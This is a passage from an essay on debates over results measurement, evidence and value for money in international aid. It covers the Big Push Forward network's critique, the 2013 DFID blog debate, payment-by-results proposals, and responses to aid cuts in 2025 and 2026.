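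The meeting took place at IDS on 22 September 2010 and became known as the Big Push Back. *The Big Push Back (and push forward)* (2010), a notice on a website for evaluators, describes some seventy practitioners and researchers worried that funders supported only programmes designed to deliver easily measurable results. In her concept note for the meeting, *The Political and Ideological Context of Assessing and Reporting* (2010), Eyben asked why agencies were reducing learning and accountability to "bureaucratic-driven counting". Three weeks after the meeting, Duncan Green republished her account of the day in *Is the aid industry's audit culture becoming a threat to accountability?* (2010), a post on his Oxfam blog.

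In April 2011 the organisers launched a network called the Big Push Forward. In their first blog post, they wrote that terms such as "hard evidence" and "value for money" concealed "definitional tussles, vested interests and contested worldviews". They wanted to use a mixture of methods, not to reject evidence, and they objected that funders treated some ways of knowing as more legitimate than others. The network was informal and, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *The Big Push Forward*, had support from several donors.

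Chris Roche, Cathy Shutt and Brendan Whitty joined as conveners in mid-2011, and the group held workshops in Europe, Nigeria, the United States and Australia. About sixty people, including staff of the Australian aid agency, came to one in Melbourne that October. Roche (2011) reports in *The Big Push forward* that not all of them were sympathetic. Marc Purcell, who ran the Australian NGOs' umbrella group, thought it might not be a bad thing for economists to look at the work of "pampered NGOs". Patricia Rogers, a professor of evaluation, raised questions that apply to the critics' favoured methods as much as to the donors'. She noticed that many of the proposals relied on sharing examples of good practice, and asked who decided that a practice was good and how anyone would distinguish an idea that sounded good from one that could be shown to make a difference.

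People shared stories about the results agenda over coffee and beer, but few wrote them down because they feared sceptical journalists, ridicule or losing their jobs. The network tried to collect practitioners' experiences. In January 2013, Eyben and Roche opened a debate with two senior DFID officials with *The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, in which they acknowledged that they needed more information before drawing firmer conclusions.

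That April the network held a conference, The Politics of Evidence, under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some participants still refused to present a case, even orally, and others would not allow theirs to be published. The remaining cases went into *The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development* (2015), edited by Eyben, Guijt, Roche and Shutt. Its contributors also chose carefully what to leave out.

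This reluctance is some evidence that people felt under pressure, but it also makes the case harder to check because nobody else can examine the stories they withheld. Staff who were satisfied with their logframes also had less reason to attend a conference called the Big Push Back.

### Power that people hold, and power that nobody holds

Eyben and Guijt use "power" in two senses. In one, power is an asset controlled by a person or organisation, such as a minister, a foundation with money or a think tank with prestige. The political question is then who controls the definition of a result. The book's chapter on Sweden, for example, treats 30 years of argument between ministers and aid staff in this way.

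In the other sense, power consists of habits, rules and shared assumptions that shape what people say and do, often without anyone noticing. Nobody in particular controls them. A chief executive is as subject to them as a junior officer, and a decision made at the top may turn out quite differently than intended because so many other people influence it.

Eyben finds both kinds of power on the board of the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund to which the UK was then the largest contributor. In June 2014 the board adopted a new funding model that withheld 30% of funds until a recipient government had achieved results fixed in advance, including measures of what children had learned. The UK, the United States and Australia wanted a larger share paid on these terms. They used the power of their money to influence what governments would treat as success in education.

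A board member who represented civil society opposed the idea in principle. He valued education as a way for children to learn to imagine their world differently and act to change it, and he feared that test results would become the only measure. He wrote to Eyben, "I don't think the Board really understood the implications of this". Other members were uneasy too, but found it hard to argue against something called results. Eyben attributes their difficulty to the second kind of power.

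The episode can be read in other ways. Most of the board refused to risk more than 30% on an experiment whose planned pilot had not taken place, so the largest donor did not get all it wanted. Some members may have found the case for paying by results persuasive. Eyben and Guijt argue that people comply because they have absorbed a way of thinking, but offer no way to tell them apart from people who have considered the idea and agree with it.

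The Big Push Back is more convincing when it describes people going along with a demand they openly think foolish. It reports a phone call from a senior manager at a large UN agency that had resisted a donor government's demands for months. The donor's own officials "knew it was ridiculous", he said, but they called it political, and his agency eventually agreed because it needed the money. The donor's officials apparently felt no freer than he did, even though their government's money was decisive.

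To explain how such a requirement survives, Eyben and Guijt use six practices described in *Power and Organizations* (2006), by Stewart Clegg, David Courpasson and Nelson Phillips. The network's material contains an example of each.

| Practice | An example from aid |
|---|---|
| Keep members in and outsiders out, and misrepresent other realities | The public hears mostly good news about the results agenda, while staff discuss its faults in private |
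| Divide work into long chains, so that people at the top stay far from the effects of their power | Official agencies are at one end of the aid chain and community organisations at the other |
| Keep staff so busy that they seldom reflect | Swiss aid staff warned in 2013 that budget cycles must not squeeze out time for reflection |
| Oblige intermediaries to carry out decisions from higher up | An official tells Eyben to complete the matrix |
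| Make the people subject to power complicit in it | Eyben supplies a number |
| Apply science that is supposedly free of values | "Best practice" promises a single optimum way to get value for money |

The list is not evidence that a particular reporting system does harm, because a good hospital also divides its labour and keeps its staff busy. The list does help explain why Eyben's funder had little reason to change its guidance. The official passed on the instruction, Eyben filled in the box, and anyone higher up who looked at the file would have found it complete.

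Participants at the 2013 conference also distinguished evidence of what works from evidence about performance. *The politics of evidence* (2020), a summary of the conference report, calls these big "E" and small "e". For the course that trains 120 nurses, big "E" evidence would be a study showing that patients fare better in clinics whose nurses have taken such a course. Small "e" evidence would be the NGO's count of nurses who completed the course. DFID asked for big "E" evidence in its business cases and small "e" evidence in its logframes.

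An NGO can hit every target for a course that does patients no good, or run a well-tested course badly. Different people also have power over these two kinds of evidence. Researchers have a large say in which studies count as strong, and Eyben and Guijt took their conference title from a 2008 volume on why institutions regard qualitative research as less rigorous. Funders and managers choose the indicators. Eyben's invented number was small "e", so the success of randomised trials would not answer her complaint.

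### Change that a funder can specify in advance

The network's main charge is that results tools favour some kinds of change over others. Green (2015), in *The Politics of Results & Evidence*, quotes Guijt's concluding chapter, which defines transformational development as aiming to change any power structures that keep people unequal, treat them unjustly or deny them their human rights.

A funder who pays for specified results has to agree them with the grantee before work begins. This is fairly easy for vaccinations but much harder for a change in power relations, because the landlords, husbands or officials who stand to lose will react in ways nobody can predict. An NGO that needs the grant therefore has good reason to propose something it can promise. There is also a difficulty of principle, because if the purpose is for people with little power to decide what to demand, a funder who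 writes the demand into the logframe has already decided for them.

Shutt's chapter, which Eyben summarises, contrasts transformational development with what she calls transactional development. In transactional development, aid is an investment by donors and taxpayers, who set the standard of good value and buy services under contract. In transformational development, aid is part of a project of social justice, citizens and governments in recipient countries have the greatest need to learn from the evidence, and some outcomes cannot be known in advance. Shutt adds that a drive for efficiency can increase inequity, since funders are likely to cut the costs of their least powerful partners most. In openDemocracy's *does value for money help or hinder search for social transformation*, she gives the example of bed nets against malaria. Narrow calculations might favour them because their effects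 seem easy to measure, even where they are not the more cost-effective way to promote longer-term development.

The contrast is too simple. A contract to vaccinate children may reach families whom the local clinic has always turned away, and people can waste money in a partnership based on solidarity. Most programmes probably have something of both. The book's case studies are more useful than this contrast because they show what people wanted to do and what hindered them.

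Ola Abu Alghaib, who chaired a Palestinian network of disabled women's groups, wanted its members to have time and space to build confidence before they entered national politics to claim their rights. The network negotiated a grant from a UN agency committed to women's rights, but the agency insisted that the groups form a national advocacy coalition and deliver measurable policy change within two years. Abu Alghaib spoke to the 2013 conference by video link from Ramallah. Green found her written account harrowing and quotes her complaint that the organisation "became a stranger in our own project".

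The agency and the network disagreed only partly about measurement. It was possible to count how many women came to meetings and how many spoke, or to ask members each year how confident they felt. But the agency, which had the money, wanted a campaign, while the network wanted to prepare for one. The two-year limit made the disagreement worse because it left no time for both. This account comes only from the network's side, and the agency may have had reasons that Abu Alghaib did not know or accept. Even so, the agency overruled the women on how to pursue their rights, despite its own commitment to those rights.

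The other case is an evaluation that Vicky Johnson and a team of Nepalese researchers carried out around 2001. They studied the work of HICODEF, a local partner of the charity ActionAid, in hill villages where children had the job of collecting water. The water programme's taps were too high for them, and Johnson reports in *Valuing Children's Knowledge* that the children had to hang off the taps. Evaluators who only counted the taps would have missed this and recorded a success. The children suggested adding steps, and HICODEF now builds them in all its water programmes.

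ActionAid and HICODEF wanted to hear from children because some of their projects had had unexpected effects. One scheme to raise women's incomes had led children to drop out of school to look after goats. Johnson's team asked children to draw maps of their surroundings, rank their household tasks and keep diaries of the hours they spent at work and at school. The children also scored HICODEF's projects on a grid. This produced figures, as a normal logframe does, but the children, as users of the taps, had chosen the indicators themselves.

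Johnson went back about ten years later to ask what had become of this evidence. She also revisited two evaluations in Britain, one of a Save the Children scheme for projects led by young people and one of 19 government-funded projects for children in Croydon, south London. Managers generally called what children said "soft" and figures "more concrete". They told her they had felt freer to explore other ways of knowing in the 1990s and were now under pressure to produce numbers. The evaluators in Croydon responded with a coding system that turned children's visual work into scores as well as quotations.

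One Croydon manager at first considered the children's evidence "pink and fluffy", but by the end of the five-year evaluation she had retrained her staff and changed her monitoring to take account of it. Johnson found that managers usually changed their minds after spending time with the evaluators and the children. In Nepal, adults in one village were still listening to the children's club a decade later, while adults in the other villages she revisited had stopped. In the village where adults still listened, a boy had organised the other children and grown up to be a local journalist.

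Johnson had carried out all three original evaluations. She concedes that this could introduce bias, but thinks it also let people talk to her frankly. The story of the taps does not depend much on her judgement, because anyone can see whether a tap has steps. It is a modest example of transformation, though. The children got water more easily, but most of the adults went back to ignoring them. Girls from one low-status group could participate only gradually, as the fieldworkers began to learn their language, Magar. Two of the evaluations were in Britain, so discounting what children know is not unique to foreign aid.

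### How this differs from Natsios's complaint

Eyben quotes Natsios to support her argument, and both hold that countable services tend to displace transformational work. But Natsios uses "transformation" to mean lasting change in institutions and policy. A competent health ministry that never consults disabled women could meet his standard but would fail Guijt's. The two meanings diverge widely in Abu Alghaib's case, where the UN agency demanded a change in national policy. Natsios wants donors to pursue that sort of result, but her network experienced the demand as an imposition.

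Natsios and the network also disagree about who should have more control. Natsios wants to return discretion from the overseers to development professionals. The network asks whose knowledge counts, and it asks this about professionals too. An officer free of inspectors still decides which village gets a school and what the school is for. Natsios does want evaluators to interview the people a programme is meant to help, which the network would surely welcome, but the evaluators would still be the ones judging the programme.

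The network also does not share Natsios's confidence in numerical measures of health work. Eyben cites a 2014 study in which Jasmine Gideon and Fenella Porter concluded that the results-based approach of two global public-private partnerships undermined gender equality by separating women's health from the social and political conditions that shape it. She also draws on Paul Farmer, a professor of global health at Harvard, to suggest that a refusal to invest in whole health systems may have contributed to the Ebola epidemic. In the passage she quotes, Farmer complains of people who want simple solutions and proof of a high return. His complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that results reporting helped Ebola to spread.

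Eyben traces the results agenda to the economic theory of principals and agents, whereas Natsios mostly blames particular laws and offices. In this theory, the principal supplies the money and the agent does the work. Each is assumed to pursue their own interests, so the principal has to offer rewards or threaten penalties. Eyben thinks the theory has become so familiar that managers forget it is one theory of behaviour among several. In the 19th century the British government applied this approach to elementary schools by basing teachers' pay on their pupils' measurable results. It had abandoned the system by the end of the century because checking results was expensive and the system harmed children's education.

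Donors have since returned to payment by results, and the two critiques differ on it. Birdsall, in her foreword to Natsios's essay, had presented measured results as a way to reduce supervision, and her think tank promoted payment by results for aid. Eyben replies that the funder still defines the result. Her example is a 2012 scoping study, commissioned by DFID, for a bond under which private investors would finance family planning and get their money back if it succeeded. The study stressed the need for a case that would appeal to investors and to the funders who would repay them, but she found only one reference in it to what the governments of the countries concerned might value. Payment by results also normally comes with lighter financial reporting, but Eyben says DFID went on demanding detailed accounts from its grantees. An organisation in that position must satisfy the auditors Natsios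 complained of and also meet a target somebody else chose.

### Where the agenda helped, and who was missing

The conveners set out to resist bureaucratic protocols and found that the effects varied more than they had expected. Eyben and Guijt write that the results agenda "was not necessarily harmful" and could lead to better design, learning and accountability. The network's survey of practitioners suggested that opinions of the agenda depended on a person's job and place in the aid system. Eyben and Guijt point out that they and their fellow conveners belonged to the most negative group, mainly academics and consultants.

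Australian NGO staff who met in Melbourne in August 2013 gave a similarly mixed account. They welcomed clearer aims, more time and money for monitoring and evaluation, and results they could show to the public. But they thought that frameworks built around adding up data left less room to learn and made it harder to record valuable unplanned outcomes. Shutt was wary of value for money but had some praise for it. *The Politics of Evidence*, a review of the book on the website Thought Provokers, quotes the judgement that it encouraged "healthy and long-overdue debates" by forcing practitioners to explain why they thought their work was worth paying for.

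Britain's official aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, supported the critics' complaint about short horizons in findings that Roche quoted when the book came out. The commission credited the results agenda with more disciplined measurement and greater accountability for British aid. But it also found that some of DFID's tools had unintentionally drawn attention to the quantity of results over their quality, and to short-term achievements over lasting impact. The average programme lasted only three years. However, the commission was writing about how to make DFID more effective, and the passages Roche quotes do not discuss whether DFID should be the one to define success.

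Eyben reports a study of women's rights organisations in Bangladesh and Ghana whose leaders thought that their relationship with a donor mattered more than any reporting tool. Donors' demands for management systems and reports had made the organisations stronger, especially where the relationship was long and trusting. But the same tools discouraged them from planning for social transformation when funding was short-term and unpredictable, donors had pooled their money, and direct contact had declined. If this holds more widely, donors could help such groups a good deal by funding them for longer, even if they kept the same indicators.

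The network could not afford to pay for travel to the 2013 conference, so most participants worked for aid agencies, managed or advised projects that the agencies funded, or were consultants and researchers. Apart from Abu Alghaib's, the experiences of organisations in aid-receiving countries were largely absent, and Eyben and Guijt say the same of the book. This gap matters more for these critics than it would for Natsios, because their argument is about whose knowledge gets left out. A women's group in Ghana might resent a donor's logframe but also want more figures than the donor publishes, to see how much of the money reached Ghana.

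Roche's own chapter complicates the idea that funders are the main obstacle to hearing from such groups. He describes an NGO he knew from the inside that made significant efforts to become more accountable to the people it served, but the aim never became "mission critical". He attributes this partly to other priorities that became more pressing as funding growth stalled, and partly to his and his colleagues' failure to reconcile the different ideas of accountability within the organisation. They would have had this second problem even if no donor had required a logframe.

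## The case for measured results and tested evidence

In January 2013, two senior DFID officials answered the Big Push Forward on From Poverty to Power, Duncan Green's Oxfam blog. Chris Whitty, a doctor, was DFID's chief scientific adviser and director of research, and Stefan Dercon was its chief economist. (Brendan Whitty, who helped run the Big Push Forward, is a different person.) Eyben and Roche wrote the opening post and had the last word, because Whitty and Dercon chose not to write again. The debate attracted more readers than any previous debate on the blog.

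### The "anti-politics firewall"

Eyben and Roche argued that "evidence" in aid had come to mean proof of what works, above all from experimental trials. This usage had spread from clinical practice to other British policy after 1997, when a new government wanted to show that it followed facts rather than ideology. They doubted that the methods could be applied so widely, citing Tony Harrison, who argued in the collection *What Works?* that such methods suited the treatment of individuals but not whole communities, where people disagree about what the problem is.

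Their main criticism was that evidence-based methods build "an anti-politics firewall" around aid. A donor that offers tested best practice can claim to deliver value for money while leaving the country's politics alone. For example, if most girls in a district leave school at 12, a donor could test whether free uniforms keep them in school longer without ever asking why the council pays for a secondary school for boys and none for girls.

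Eyben and Roche feared that donors would see people as "subjects requiring treatment" and forget that they were citizens with a political voice. They noted that many development projects called themselves laboratories, among them the World Bank's Gender Innovation Lab and J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. They also thought that donors who ignored power could not stay out of politics and might end up serving whoever already held power.

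The post gives no example of a donor whose trials led it to overlook something political. But the risk is easy to see, because a trial provides evidence only on the question its designers chose.

### What happened when doctors tested their own advice

Whitty and Dercon (2013), in *The evidence debate continues*, complained that their critics were attacking straw men. They said nobody thinks aid can be purely technical, and they agreed that power is central to policy. They began their own case with medicine, where the last senior doctors to oppose evidence-based practice were about to retire when Whitty was training. These doctors would pat him on the arm and explain that every patient and every family was different, so nobody could generalise from a mass of data. Critics of evidence-based aid now say much the same about communities.

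The old doctors lost the argument, and the likelihood of dying from a heart attack fell by 40% in ten years. Whitty and Dercon credit evidence-based care for the fall, though they do not say how much came from better treatment and how much from other causes, such as less smoking. They also credit evidence from many disciplines with helping to reduce child deaths in Africa at record speed.

Medicine progressed partly because doctors stopped using treatments that experts agreed should work but that failed when tested. According to Whitty and Dercon, this has happened in every discipline and every country where people have begun to test experts' solutions rigorously. They saw no reason why development should be an exception, and thought mistakes there mattered more because the people affected were more vulnerable.

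Green found this their most convincing point. In *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate?* (2013), he wrote that the proper role of evidence might be to show that things do *not* work. He had seen this at Oxfam, where a review that found no impact made staff re-examine all their assumptions.

Whitty and Dercon then turned to the harm done by not knowing what works. Much of what aid agencies do has very little evidence behind it, they wrote, so nobody knows which parts are pointless, though the lack of evidence does not make the work itself pointless. Some of it probably works better than its staff think, much of it works less well, and some of it harms poor people without anyone noticing. A pointless project, however professionally run, uses up money and skilled people that somebody else needed.

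According to the Center for Global Development's *Can We Benchmark Development Agencies on Impact?*, school computers have almost no effect on learning if nobody supplies suitable software or trains the teachers, yet they can cost more than $100 per pupil a year. Programmes that combine teacher guides, pupil materials and proper training can produce gains equal to three or four years of good schooling for every $100. An experienced official could easily choose the computers because they look modern and parents can see them. Anyone who cares about the pupils has reason to want the options tested first, whatever they think of logframes.

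Whitty and Dercon answered Harrison by pointing to methods developed over more than 30 years for measuring effects on whole communities. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign villages or clinics instead of individuals. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the programme but a lottery decides the order, so the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. The NGO that trains 120 nurses could use a stepped-wedge design at little extra cost to the clinics, since it cannot train everyone in the first month anyway.

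They added that randomised trials were one tool among many, and that qualitative research and political analysis were needed too. Green liked the sentiment but doubted that DFID acted on it. Evaluators kept telling him that the department treated randomised trials as the gold standard and other evidence as inferior.

Finally, Whitty and Dercon said that Eyben and Roche had posed a false choice by offering "power analyses" as an alternative to rigorous tests. Claims about power can be wrong too, they argued, and they cited studies whose results had surprised people, on political quotas for women in India and on community-driven development. Engineers can build a reliable bridge over the Zambezi because their predecessors tested solutions for centuries. Nobody knows nearly as well how to reduce police corruption or violence against women, and Whitty and Dercon considered this ignorance a shameful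 failure by academics and practitioners. An explanation of why the police take bribes is of limited use to an official who needs to know what an outsider can do about it.

Research on corruption can save governments money. In a 2026 post for the Center for Global Development, Rachel Glennerster and her co-authors cite British-funded research that reduced corruption in India's largest social assistance programme. The government then extended the reform nationwide, saving an estimated $1.5 billion a year.

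The argument also applies to the Big Push Forward's own beliefs. Ola Abu Alghaib wanted disabled Palestinian women to have time to build confidence before they entered national politics. It is a factual question whether this would have won them more than an immediate campaign, and she could have been mistaken about it. But no trial can settle whether the women or the UN agency should have made the decision.

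### Complex problems and neglected disciplines

Eyben and Roche (2013), in *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)*, accepted a good deal of this, including that everyone is often wrong. They thought the main remaining disagreement was about how change happens. Borrowing a distinction from Dave Snowden, a writer on complexity, they called building a bridge a complicated problem and police corruption a complex one. Engineers broadly agree on what a bridge must do and can follow established routines. A campaign against corruption involves many people who disagree about the problem, and each step they take changes the situation for the others. Eyben and Roche compared good aid workers to surfers, who watch for a promising wave and ride it. Workers cannot respond to opportunities in this way if they must deliver outcomes fixed two years earlier.

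This is a strong objection to detailed plans but a weaker one to measuring results, since people who adapt to changing conditions have to keep checking what has changed. It does limit what people can learn from a test, because a reform that worked in one city may fail in another where the police have different allies.

Eyben and Roche also asked whether economists had to discover something before DFID would accept it as evidence. They found the study of women's quotas superficial and wondered why DFID's officials had ignored a large body of political sociology on the subject. They thought the World Bank's study of community participation had exposed myths that perhaps only World Bank staff had believed. If DFID did require economists to discover things first, some of the areas that Whitty and Dercon called barren of evidence may have looked that way only because the two men had not read the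 right literature. Green suggested that they name some first-rate anthropological or sociological evidence to remove the doubt.

Eyben and Roche reported in their rejoinder that the British police had recently brought in ethnographers. Their most awkward question was whether DFID was doing the same to learn how its rules on results and value for money changed the behaviour of its staff and partners. They found it odd that people who wanted more evidence seemed reluctant to collect it on this subject. DFID had made the logframe compulsory for almost every new project two years earlier, and neither side of the debate mentioned a test of the requirement's effects.

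About 500 readers voted in an online poll, which Whitty and Dercon won by 34% to 31%. Votes for "totally confused" rose sharply near the end.

### Testing, monitoring and rewarding

Marcus Jenal, commenting on the posts, noticed that the two sides were arguing about different things. The critics described the absurd effects of the results agenda as agencies ran it, while its defenders asked whether anybody wanted to know if aid worked. Much of the confusion disappears if one distinguishes between testing whether a kind of programme works, monitoring whether a particular project delivers, and rewarding people or organisations according to the figures.

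Testing produces what participants at the Big Push Forward's conference later called big "E" evidence, and monitoring produces small "e" evidence. Rewarding ties money to the figures. A funder might pay the NGO that trains nurses £2,500 for each nurse who finishes, or use the number who finish to decide whether that NGO or a rival gets the next grant.

Almost everything Whitty and Dercon wrote supports testing. The history of medicine is a reason to test a treatment before thousands of doctors prescribe it, but it doesn't justify asking every clinic for quarterly figures. Nor does it support DFID's target of 11 million children in school, which the department could have met even if the children learned nothing.

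The development economist Owen Barder compared aid to medicine in *What are the results agenda?* (2012). A doctor does not run a trial every time she prescribes a medicine, he wrote, but she should know that somebody has shown it to be safe and effective. By the same logic, most aid projects need no impact evaluation of their own if they use a method that has already passed one. John Burton, a reader, replied that the comparison had limits because aid depends on its setting more than drugs do.

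The firewall charge is also about testing, but better trials would not answer it, because it concerns who chooses the questions and what happens to the answers. Enrique Mendizabal, another commenter, asked whether British people would be happy for USAID to fund a large evidence-based campaign to reform the National Health Service. He argued that in Britain evidence competes with values, traditions and political calculation, and people accept that, whereas in Malawi foreign experts usually decide health policy on what passes for evidence at the time. He wanted donors to spend more on universities in poorer countries, so that people there could have these arguments themselves.

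The case for monitoring is more modest. MFAN, an American network that campaigns for better aid, wants the State Department to record who is eligible for each service, who receives it and what it costs. Without these records, an agency cannot tell whether a project delivered the programme that researchers tested, or calculate its cost-effectiveness. MFAN adds that records are not enough, and that officials should also consult evidence of cost-effectiveness before they design a programme. Natsios's complaint about staff time and Eyben's complaint about her matrix are mostly objections to how donors monitor, and a donor could address many of these objections without giving up any trials.

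Richmond (2013), in *Theory's fine, but what about practice?*, described the benefits from inside an NGO. She ran Oxfam's work on performance and accountability, and recalled that five years earlier people in jobs like hers had struggled to get senior managers to listen. The results agenda brought them managers' attention and a larger budget. But she worried about smaller charities, which could not afford to meet the standards that Oxfam was helping to set.

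Rewards are the hardest of the three to defend, because they give people a reason to make the figures look good. Richmond observed that everyone wants to put a tick in the box and nobody wants to run the project that became famous for failing. This is a problem for Whitty and Dercon, whose best argument depends on people finding and admitting failures. An NGO that will lose its grant if a trial goes badly may prefer not to have one.

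*Can We Benchmark Development Agencies on Impact?* shows how easily a test can become a ranking. It proposes that experts compare each aid agency's 10 to 20 largest programmes with the ten most effective approaches in the same field. A programme that matched one exactly would score 100%, and a partial match 75% or 50%. The paper acknowledges a "measurability bias" and warns that tuberculosis screening may be excellent value in one country but redundant in another that already does enough of it. It also suggests that if a project's description mentions no approach on the list, evaluators might assume the project is unlikely to be using one. An agency could then improve its score by rewriting its descriptions, even if every trial behind the list were sound.

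### Measuring more in order to control less

Some reformers agreed with Natsios about bureaucracy but wanted more measurement of results. Nancy Birdsall had proposed this in her foreword to Natsios's essay, as a way to reduce supervision.

Under her scheme, Cash on Delivery Aid, a donor pays in proportion to verified progress and the recipient has full authority over the money (Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff, *Cash on Delivery*, 2010). One possible measure was each additional child who finishes primary school and takes a standard test. If a donor offered £100 per child and 10,000 more children did so, the government would receive £1 million. It could hire teachers, mend the road to the school or pass the reward on to its districts, and the donor would not approve training plans or check milestones. Payment would not depend on the children's marks, but the country would learn from the test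 how much its pupils knew.

The scheme relies on rewards and removes most of the monitoring, which would free Natsios's officers from much of their paperwork, at least in schooling and health. It would do less for an adviser on land law, whose work has no obvious unit to pay for. It also moves risk to the recipient, since a government that hires teachers and then suffers a drought may spend its own money and earn nothing. Eyben's objection that the funder still has power over what counts as a result also applies, although a government could refuse the offer.

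Barder supported the idea and explained why control had grown. His post *Incentives, results and bureaucracy in aid* appeared in September 2010, days after the Big Push Back, as a reply to both that meeting and Natsios. He argued that taxpayers cannot see what aid achieves in a distant country, so they and their politicians demand whatever they can get, such as receipts, milestones and policy conditions. He compared these demands to digging up a tree every week to see how the roots are doing.

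The same ignorance helps bad practices such as tied aid persist. Tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor country, is worth an estimated 15% to 30% less than untied aid. Nobody sees this loss, while the firms that win the contracts know exactly what they gain. Barder thought good figures on results would expose the loss and give politicians a reason to care about it.

He warned that if agencies just added results to their existing systems, they would get more bureaucracy and little benefit. Natsios's history of USAID is discouraging on this point, because the agency's overseers added performance plans to the audits without giving up any existing controls. Better information makes it possible to relax control, but the people in power still have to choose to do so.

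In *What are the results agenda?*, Barder listed four reasons why people want results: to justify aid to taxpayers, to improve it, to manage aid agencies, and to cope with complexity. These reasons can conflict, because an agency that mainly wants to reassure taxpayers will not be eager to publish the failures it has to study in order to improve. Tord Steiro, a reader, added a fifth reason, to show the people a programme serves that it is worth their while. He knew of a project whose intended beneficiaries had chosen the indicators and would have refused to take part without them.

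Barder (2012), in *Seven worries about focusing on results, and how to manage them*, then addressed the critics' objections one by one. He called all seven valid and proposed a dozen remedies. He did not match the remedies to the worries, but most of the worries have a remedy that fits.

| Worry | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Results add to the paperwork | Use them to replace existing reports |
| Donors prefer quick, countable work to lasting change | Give expected future benefits a value, and judge projects as a portfolio so that some can be risky |
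| Donors impose their own priorities | Track only indicators that the country chose or that all donors share |
| Totals hide people who are hard to reach | Give those people extra weight, and say so openly |
| Targets distort behaviour, as when enrolment rises and teaching suffers | No specific remedy |
| Each donor works alone so that it can claim results | Agree on one rule for dividing the credit |
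| The figures are bogus, and donors count the same results twice | Use the same rule, run fewer but better impact evaluations, and register them publicly in advance |

The gap in the fifth row matters because perverse incentives are among the critics' main complaints. Barder also wanted an independent institute to review the evidence, modelled on the body that advises the NHS on treatments. Under his proposal, donors could spend more than perhaps £10 million on a programme only if a rigorous evaluation already supported it, or if they ran it as a trial with an evaluation attached. This rule would have stopped a large order of untested school computers. It could also have stopped large, slow efforts to reform a ministry, which are difficult to test.

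Barder's answer to the fear of complexity was more persuasive. He argued that if nobody can plan development in advance, countries have to take small steps, see which ones help and change course. Measured results should therefore replace elaborate plans and milestones. Eyben and Roche shared his view of change and also wanted feedback. They differed from him mainly in how far they trusted donors to use figures this way.

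Barder believed that the risks had largely not materialised. Several DFID staff who had privately feared that money would flow to superficial projects all later told him that it had not. Their accounts are weak evidence, and Devex's *3 big problems with how we think about results and development* reported in 2015 that Britain's aid watchdog had criticised DFID on much the same grounds.

### The defence as budgets shrink

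In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027–28, a month after the United States froze USAID's programmes. Supporters of tested evidence replied that such evidence had become more urgent, because when money is short, a programme that has no effect is more likely to displace one that saves lives.

J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* recommends that agencies add the use of evidence to programme officers' job descriptions and give larger grants to programmes shown to improve lives. 3ie, which promotes impact evaluation, wants the aid system to track how much spending draws on evidence. Both organisations produce evaluations, so they would gain if agencies followed this advice, but that does not make it wrong.

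Lore Vandewalle, in Global Challenges' *Evidence-Based Policymaking in a Time of Shrinking Aid Budgets* (2026), describes a fund that already worked this way. Development Innovation Ventures, which began inside USAID, gave small grants for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests of ideas that had shown promise, and the largest for expanding those with the greatest potential. Evaluations of its early projects suggest that every dollar invested produced about $17 in social benefits. An average like that can come from a few great successes, as venture capital intends. The fund does at least show that a public agency can take risks and measure results at the same time. It lost its place at USAID in the cuts and restarted in 2026 as an independent non-profit.

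Glennerster and her co-authors advise Britain to specialise. Its aid ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), cannot be expert in everything, so it should help governments to run a few well-tested programmes, such as teaching pupils by what they already know instead of by age. Glennerster discloses that she chairs an African NGO that does this. They would judge British expertise by whether governments deliver such programmes, reach large numbers of people and contribute their own money. Only the first criterion comes from trials. The last is close to what Natsios wanted, since a government that pays for a service is more likely to keep it going.

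Members of Parliament also defended measurement, with reservations. The International Development Committee's *Assessing Value, Ensuring Impact* (2025) called value for money essential to protecting the most vulnerable people from the effects of aid cuts. But the committee objected that the FCDO's published guidance defined value in terms of the British taxpayer, whereas DFID had defined it as improving poor people's lives. It also found that rigorous monitoring requirements could keep small local organisations from competing for British funds. During earlier cuts, some teams had reduced spending on monitoring and evaluation to protect services. The committee wanted the FCDO to ringfence the monitoring and evaluation budget and help smaller organisations meet the requirements.

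Some at the Center for Global Development disagreed that scarcity called for continuing the same approach. Its *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough. Aid Must Be Transformational* argues that a cost-effectiveness ratio can show the cheapest way to prevent child deaths, but not whether to spend on child health or on helping firms to export. It uses "transformational" in a third sense, to mean economic growth. A keyword search of completed trials in poorer countries found that only about a third measured outcomes tied directly to growth. The share that studied growth may be smaller, because the keywords included "income" and "employment", which many anti-poverty trials would mention.

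By then, Dercon had moved closer to the critics. He still approved of DFID's attention to value for money, and told the committee in 2025 that other governments were asking how the department had done it. But Dercon (2026) warned in *Making aid work in the new geopolitical era* that a preference for short-term results with clean evidence could crowd out work on institutions. When donors pay for vaccines and schools, a government has less need to raise taxes for them. Although Nigeria and Ghana have similar incomes, aid supplied 44% of Nigeria's public health spending per person in 2023 and about 12% of Ghana's, and Nigeria's infant mortality is more than twice as high.

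The comparison cannot show that aid caused the neglect, because donors may have stepped in where a government was already failing. But it does identify something an ordinary trial would miss, since researchers can establish that a vaccination programme saves lives without learning what the government does with the money this frees up. Dercon counts the lives saved as a real achievement, and his warning does not contradict what he and Whitty wrote about testing in 2013.

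Dercon now wants donors to study local politics closely, as Eyben and Roche had urged. But he would have donors use that knowledge to favour countries whose elites are committed to development and to support reformers in those countries. Eyben and Roche had also asked donors to examine their own power, while Dercon's proposal would leave donors to judge which governments and reformers deserve support.

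## The view that staff can make results requirements workable

Janet Vähämäki, a researcher in Stockholm who studies organisations, expects donors to keep demanding results whoever wins the argument about them. She worked for Sida, Sweden's main aid agency, and for the Swedish foreign ministry before becoming a researcher, and she wrote the chapter on Sweden in the Big Push Forward's 2015 book. She thinks results requirements can do harm, but that how much they do depends on how officials handle them. She and Susanna Alexius developed this view into a book, *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?* (Alexius and Vähämäki 2024).

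### Four results initiatives at Sida

In *The Rise and Fall of ‘Results Initiatives’ in Swedish Development Aid*, Vähämäki (2018) follows four schemes that Sida launched in 1971, 1981, 1998 and 2012. Each added to the agency's existing reporting, and none lasted more than about ten years. She writes that until 2006 Sida acted voluntarily, copying organisations it respected or keeping up with professional standards.

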